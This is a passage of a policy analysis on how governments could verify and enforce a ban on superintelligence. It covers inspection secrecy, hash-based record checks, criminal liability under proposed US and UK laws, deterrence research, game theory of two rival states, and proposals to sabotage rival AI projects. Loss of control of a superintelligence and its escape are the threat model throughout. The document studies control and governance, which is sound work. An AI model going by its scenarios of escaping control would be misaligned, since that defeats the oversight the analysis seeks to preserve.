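
Regulators would collect many secrets. Under the American bill, companies would send the new department their plans before development begins, Roll Call reports. The testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would let the energy secretary request a model's code, training data and weights, according to CongressDocket. A single office might then hold the most valuable files of every leading developer, so spies would no longer need to break into each company separately. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

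It would be safer for officials to examine models on the company's premises and take nothing away. ControlAI's draft allows this, but it also lets inspectors copy records. The draft lets officials use what they learn only to carry out or enforce the Act, but sets no penalty for officials who break that rule.

Giving inspectors access to model weights makes a leak more likely, as companies may object, but the effect is usually small. Suppose each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. With 1,000 employees who have access, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding 20 inspectors raises it to 64%. A company worried about leaks should therefore start by limiting access among its own employees, since cutting the number with access to 100 lowers the chance to under 10%, or about 11% with the inspectors.

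Inspectors who work for a rival government would be expected to report what they see. American officials rejected the germ-weapons protocol partly because they feared it would expose trade secrets and biodefence work. Arms controllers have found partial answers. During a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, while the inspectors choose some of the rooms at random. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on a machine that would measure a warhead out of sight and show only whether it passed. The hosts had to worry that the machine might record more than it showed, and the inspectors had to worry that the hosts had rigged it to show a pass. The work ended without any government using the machine on its warheads.

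Computer records have one advantage over warheads, which is that an operator can give inspectors a short fingerprint of a file, produced by a mathematical function, without handing over the file itself. Changing a single digit of the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. Inspectors could collect fingerprints of all the training records as the work goes on, then ask to see a few records of their choice in a sealed room. If a record no longer matched its fingerprint, the operator must have altered it. The inspectors would see very little of the operator's work, and the operator could not alter records undetected after learning which ones the inspectors wanted.

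Such checks are only as reliable as the cryptography behind them. The companies have not said which algorithms their December findings affect, so outsiders cannot tell whether existing designs for AI inspections use those algorithms. HAWK, which Claude weakened in July, was meant for the new generation of signatures. A treaty that relies on fingerprints and signed records would need a way to replace the algorithms quickly. Governments would also have to tell each other when they found a weakness, though an intelligence agency that found one might prefer to keep it secret.

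### Thresholds and tests that nobody may see

The regulator has to decide how much of its own work to publish. Publishing a compute threshold reveals little, since 10²⁴ FLOP is only a quantity, but publishing a capability threshold may reveal more. If a regulator announced that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete a particular series of tasks, a reckless developer could train for exactly those tasks. The questions in a test on biological weapons could themselves be harmful.

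ControlAI's draft law would require ministers to give Parliament a statement of the ways developers might make an AI better at a listed skill, such as hacking or developing weapons, and to review it at least every six months. The draft lets ministers keep parts of two other documents confidential but makes no such allowance for this one, so a thorough statement could give useful advice to the people the law is meant to stop. The draft would guard test results more closely. Inspectors could forbid a company to keep the detailed results of their tests, and ministers could release only general conclusions that revealed nothing about the methods.

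Tests have to stay secret so that developers cannot train for them, but a company that learns only that its model failed cannot tell what to fix or whether the testers made a mistake. This is a bigger problem in a criminal trial, where the defence is normally entitled to see the evidence. A 1980 American law lets prosecutors replace classified evidence with a summary if the judge thinks the defendant can still get a fair trial. Otherwise, prosecutors may have to either reveal the secret or drop charges. A regulator that built its cases on secret tests would often face that choice.

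The American system for secret inventions offers a partial solution. If officials consider an invention in a patent application dangerous to national security, they can order the inventor to keep it secret. More than 5,000 such orders are in force. The public knows the law exists, and each inventor knows what the order covers. An AI regulator could likewise publish a general rule and tell each developer in confidence how it applies to a planned model. This would give known companies fair warning but would do little for newcomers who have never dealt with the regulator.

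Keeping the tests secret also leaves the public unable to judge whether the regulator is too strict, too lax or too friendly with the companies it meets in private. Publishing old tests would help, once so many models can pass them that they reveal no secrets. Someone independent would need clearance to examine current tests. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, would be an obvious choice. Under ControlAI's draft, the committee would see the government's full emergency plans, but ministers would not have to show it the tests.

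## Punishing and stopping violators at home and abroad

Once inspectors have found a forbidden AI system, the police and courts can make its owner stop if the owner is in their own country, but no court can make another country stop, so governments have to rely on persuasion, pressure or force. Premise 5 of the argument from existing bans, that governments can stop violators, therefore needs separate support for violators at home and for those abroad.

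### What prosecutors would have to prove

Sanders and Casar liken their 20-year maximum sentence for AI developers to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but those penalties are much harsher. The U.S. Code sets a minimum of 25 years for anyone who unlawfully helps to develop an atomic weapon. The same chapter also sets a 20-year maximum for lesser violations meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

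The AI offences would be easier to commit, however, because prosecutors would have to prove less about the defendant's state of mind.

| Offence | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| US: helping to develop an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| US: making or holding a germ for use as a weapon | Knowledge | Up to life |
| US: holding a germ with no peaceful justification | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
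| US: dealing in 400 grams or more of a fentanyl mixture | Knowledge or intent | 10 years to life |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years |
| ControlAI's draft: developing superintelligence | Intent or recklessness | Up to life |
| ControlAI's draft: deploying or operating it | Intent | Up to life |
| ControlAI's draft: breaking the rules on training precautions | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | None; a fine |

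People act knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing. They are reckless, in the usual sense, if they see a serious risk and take it without good reason. Under strict liability, the prosecution does not have to prove any state of mind. For example, a British driver who breaks the speed limit commits an offence even if a faulty speedometer showed that he was within it.

The U.S. Code can require proof that a person acted knowingly in atomic weapons cases because nobody builds an atomic weapon by accident. An AI company, however, may train a model to write software and find out afterwards that it can do far more. If prosecutors had to prove that the company meant to build a superintelligence, they might not have a case until it was too late to prosecute. This is the best argument for punishing recklessness as well. Schlangen points out in Reason that the American bill does so.

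ControlAI's draft defines recklessness broadly enough to cover a developer who "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk, so someone who never thought about the danger could be guilty. English courts have moved away from this idea. In 2003 the House of Lords quashed the arson convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. It held that people are not reckless about a risk they have not noticed. That rule makes more sense for children than for companies with safety departments. The draft also compares the developer with a reasonable person who has the same knowledge, expertise and resources, so a court would not judge a student by OpenAI's standard.

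### The presumption of substantial risk

ControlAI's draft would reduce what prosecutors have to prove in two ways. If a developer's work materially improved one of the listed precursor skills, the court would have to presume that the work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. If the developer also broke a rule on training precautions, and the breach was materially connected to that risk, the breach would be enough to establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

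Suppose a university group trains a model to repair faults in hospital software. The model also gets better at breaking into computers, so the court presumes a substantial risk. The regulations required the group to filter hacking manuals out of the training data, and it missed some. Unless there is evidence that the group took proper care, the prosecution has made its case for an offence that carries life imprisonment, without showing that anyone wanted or expected a superintelligence. If the group had meant to improve the model's hacking, even to test the hospitals' defences, it could be guilty of the intentional offence. It would be no defence to that charge that the group meant well or that the work was part of research for another purpose.

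American law on biological weapons is much more lenient toward researchers than the British draft. The offence in the U.S. Code excludes "bona fide research", and when Congress passed the statute, it declared that it did not intend to restrict peaceful science. Supporters of the British draft can answer that a research exemption would make an AI ban ineffective, because every company that builds frontier models is doing research. They can add that life imprisonment is only the maximum sentence, and that a judge must consider the offender's seniority, precautions and cooperation.

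That answer justifies doing without proof of intent, but not presuming the risk, because prosecutors would have the model and its test results and could call experts to explain how dangerous the work was. The draft also leaves unclear whether a developer may rebut the presumption. In a 2001 drug case, most of the law lords read a clause that put the burden of proof on the defendant as requiring him only to raise some evidence. A court might well read this bill the same way, but Parliament would do better to write that reading into it.

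Employees would face something closer to strict liability. Anyone who took part in another person's offence would count as having committed it, unless they could show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected an offence and kept quiet would probably fail this test. The rule is harsh, but it gives staff a strong reason to ask what their employer is building.

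The draft also gives companies less reason to avoid testing their models than the American bill does. Ministers would have to set up a scheme to protect developers who report an accidental result, provided they had taken the required precautions. People who inform on others before coming under investigation themselves could also be treated more leniently. Competition authorities use similar promises against price-fixing cartels, with some success. After the US Justice Department made its leniency offer more generous in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

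### Whether long sentences deter

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found good evidence that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime, but little evidence that making long sentences longer does. For example, David Lee and Justin McCrary found that young offenders in Florida committed only slightly less crime after turning 18, although adult courts gave them much longer sentences.

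Severe penalties can deter some crime. Under California's three-strikes law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated in 2007 that the law reduced felony arrests in this group by 17 to 20%, though it required a great many prison places.

A 2% chance of 20 years in prison and a 40% chance of one year both give an expected sentence of 0.4 years. Based on Nagin's evidence, the second threat should deter considerably better. So the choice between 20 years and life in the two AI bills probably matters less than whether the regulator has enough inspectors.

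Most of this research is about burglary, violence and drug crimes, which people often commit on impulse. Companies plan for months and take legal advice, so they might respond more to the size of the penalty. In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues reviewed research on corporate crime and found that combining measures, such as inspections and penalties, worked more consistently than any single measure.

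When police arrest a drug dealer, another usually takes over the customers. The leading AI companies are few, easy to find and hard to replace, so deterrence should work much better on them than on drug dealers.

But the companies also stand to gain far more. Under the British draft, a court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same limits that Britain's Online Safety Act sets for social media companies. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined £2 billion, plus up to £2.7 million for each day the offence continued. Investors who expect superintelligence to be worth trillions might accept that risk. A start-up with no turnover could be fined at most £18 million, so deterring it would depend mainly on the threat of prison for its directors.

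Under the American bill, companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution, the loss of the company's charter and a permanent end to its business. The case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows the risk of destroying a company over a conviction that is later overturned. In 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into the energy company Enron, which in effect ended a firm with about 85,000 employees. Three years later, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

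Prosecutors have been reluctant to destroy large companies since then, and they would be especially reluctant to destroy an AI company that supplies hospitals and the army. A severe penalty that officials are afraid to impose deters companies less than a smaller one that they would use. Large daily fines and orders to shut down particular systems would be easier to impose, and to reverse after a mistake.

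Punishment may come too late even if the system never escapes control, because a company that controls a superintelligence may be too powerful to prosecute. This is another good reason to have precursor offences, even if both bills define them too broadly.

The British draft does not cover work done wholly abroad, so a London developer could also avoid the ban by moving its whole operation to Dublin. American nuclear law applies inside and outside the United States but exempts the government's own weapons programme, whereas ControlAI's draft would bind the British government too. Neither kind of law can bind a foreign government.

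### When two countries would both stop

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each scores 0. If one builds it alone and keeps control, the builder gains 100 and the other loses 50. If both build it and keep control, each scores 0 because neither gets ahead. If superintelligence escapes control, each country loses 1,000, whoever built it. These numbers are invented, but the ranking of the outcomes is plausible.

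Let *p* be the chance of losing control, and assume for now that it is the same whether one country builds or both do. A country that builds alone can then expect

**(1 − p) × 100 − p × 1,000**

| Expected score for one country | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and the other stops | 45 | −10 | −120 |
| It stops and the other builds | −97.5 | −145 | −240 |
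| Both build | −50 | −100 | −200 |
| How sure it must be that the other will stop | Never sure enough | 82% | 25% |

At 5%, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and score −50, although both would prefer that neither built.

Once *p* rises above about 9%, a country no longer gains by building while the other stops. It still does better to build if the other builds, so each wants to stop only if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence it needs falls as both governments' fear of losing control grows, from 82% when *p* is 10% to 25% when *p* is 20%.

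Verification helps in both situations. At 5%, it deters cheating. If the other country responds to cheating by building as well, a cheat who is caught scores −50 instead of 45, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below about 47%. At 10% or 20%, neither country wants to cheat on a partner that stops, and inspections mainly reassure each country that the other has stopped. The Soviet germ-weapons scientists who assumed that the Americans were still making such weapons had no such reassurance.

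*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no country would defect if it understood the threat. On this view, people who expect defection imagine leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The table gives the argument limited support, since the temptation to build alone disappears well before catastrophe becomes likely.

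But both governments have to share the fear. If one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will build whatever the other does. The second will expect this and build too, even though it thinks the race could kill everyone, because −200 is better than −240.

This last result depends on the assumption that a second project adds no danger. If each project had an independent 20% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped would be 36%. Joining the race would then score −360, so the frightened country should stop even if its rival carries on. But governments in a race tend to assume that their own project is the safe one.

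### Where governments stood in December 2026

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China by a lot, according to Roll Call. He described only the gain from building superintelligence, not the chance of losing control of it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Trump's resistance to more oversight has put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

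Trump has nonetheless discussed limits with President Xi Jinping. After a summit in September 2026, their governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two men met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this.

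China's wording is compatible with building superintelligence as long as somebody controls it, and so is the agreement that UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, his "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. His government still does not support a ban. It plans to seek support for the compact during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

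None of these positions comes close to a treaty against superintelligence, but they are of some use to people who want one. If both governments already fear losing control, they mostly need reassurance, and incident reports and independent checks could provide some. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the full restrictions later. Khanna has asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is probably a more realistic aim for 2027 than a ban.

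### Pressure on a country that stays out

A treaty between the United States and China would still leave other countries free to build the banned AI. Scher and colleagues expect most of them to join because of the two powers' influence, and propose offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a country refused to join, the coalition would first withhold AI chips and the machines that make them. It could then add diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions, and finally disrupt the country's AI project directly.

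Export controls are the most promising of these measures, especially with China's help, because few companies make the equipment. They do little about chips a country already has.

Economic sanctions have a mixed record. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, counts about a third of 204 cases as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had examined the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Such counts may slightly understate the effect of sanctions, because they leave out threats that succeed before any sanctions are imposed. Still, sanctions alone rarely make governments give up something they consider vital to their security, as North Korea's nuclear program shows.

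Sabotage and air strikes can delay a programme, but their later effects are hard to predict. Around 2010 a computer worm, which reporters traced to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them within about a year. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret weapons programme. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, which never rebuilt it.

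*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that members might have to use force against a country that insisted on building superintelligence, and argues that they should make this clear in advance so that nobody miscalculates. It cites the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes are weak support for using force, because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium afterwards.

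The UN Charter also allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and a training run is not an armed attack. The United States and China could get approval for a strike on a smaller country if Russia, Britain and France did not veto it, but each could veto a strike on itself.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the great powers will restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now head of AI at Meta) argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it, so the rival would expect sabotage and hold back. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

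The threatened response would escalate in steps, from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this deterrent already roughly exists. They want governments to make it more stable by telling one another what would provoke an attack, and by building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

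The proposal has a great advantage over a treaty because nobody has to sign anything. It also needs less goodwill, because in the two-country game a credible threat of sabotage removes the gain from building alone, even if neither government worries much about losing control.

Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. But if a government waits until a rival has finished a superintelligence, it may be too late to respond, so it has to attack based on a forecast. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that spies who watch chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods or raise the alarm over harmless work.

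Even fairly good spying would lead to many mistakes. Suppose a rival makes a dangerous attempt in 5 years out of 100, and spies notice 80% of the attempts but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over a century they would raise 4 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about 70% of the resulting attacks would hit a project that posed no such threat. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that perfect information is unnecessary, since nuclear deterrence has also had to work with uncertainty. That is fair, but a nuclear power can usually wait when it is unsure, while a state that waits to attack a rival's AI project may lose to that rival.

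Sabotaging or attacking another country's AI project could also lead to escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question whether states could reliably disable a rival's project, and whether they would risk war to try. A country that expected sabotage might bury its data centres, spread its chips over many sites or strike first. Destroying the data centres might also achieve little, because a backup of the model weights could survive elsewhere.

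David Abecassis, who later helped draft the treaty with Scher and colleagues, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threat should be tied to a clear limit, set well before anyone could build a superintelligence. Rivals would then know what to avoid, and an attacker would have time to check the evidence. But governments would have to agree on that limit and how to monitor it, which is most of what a treaty would require.
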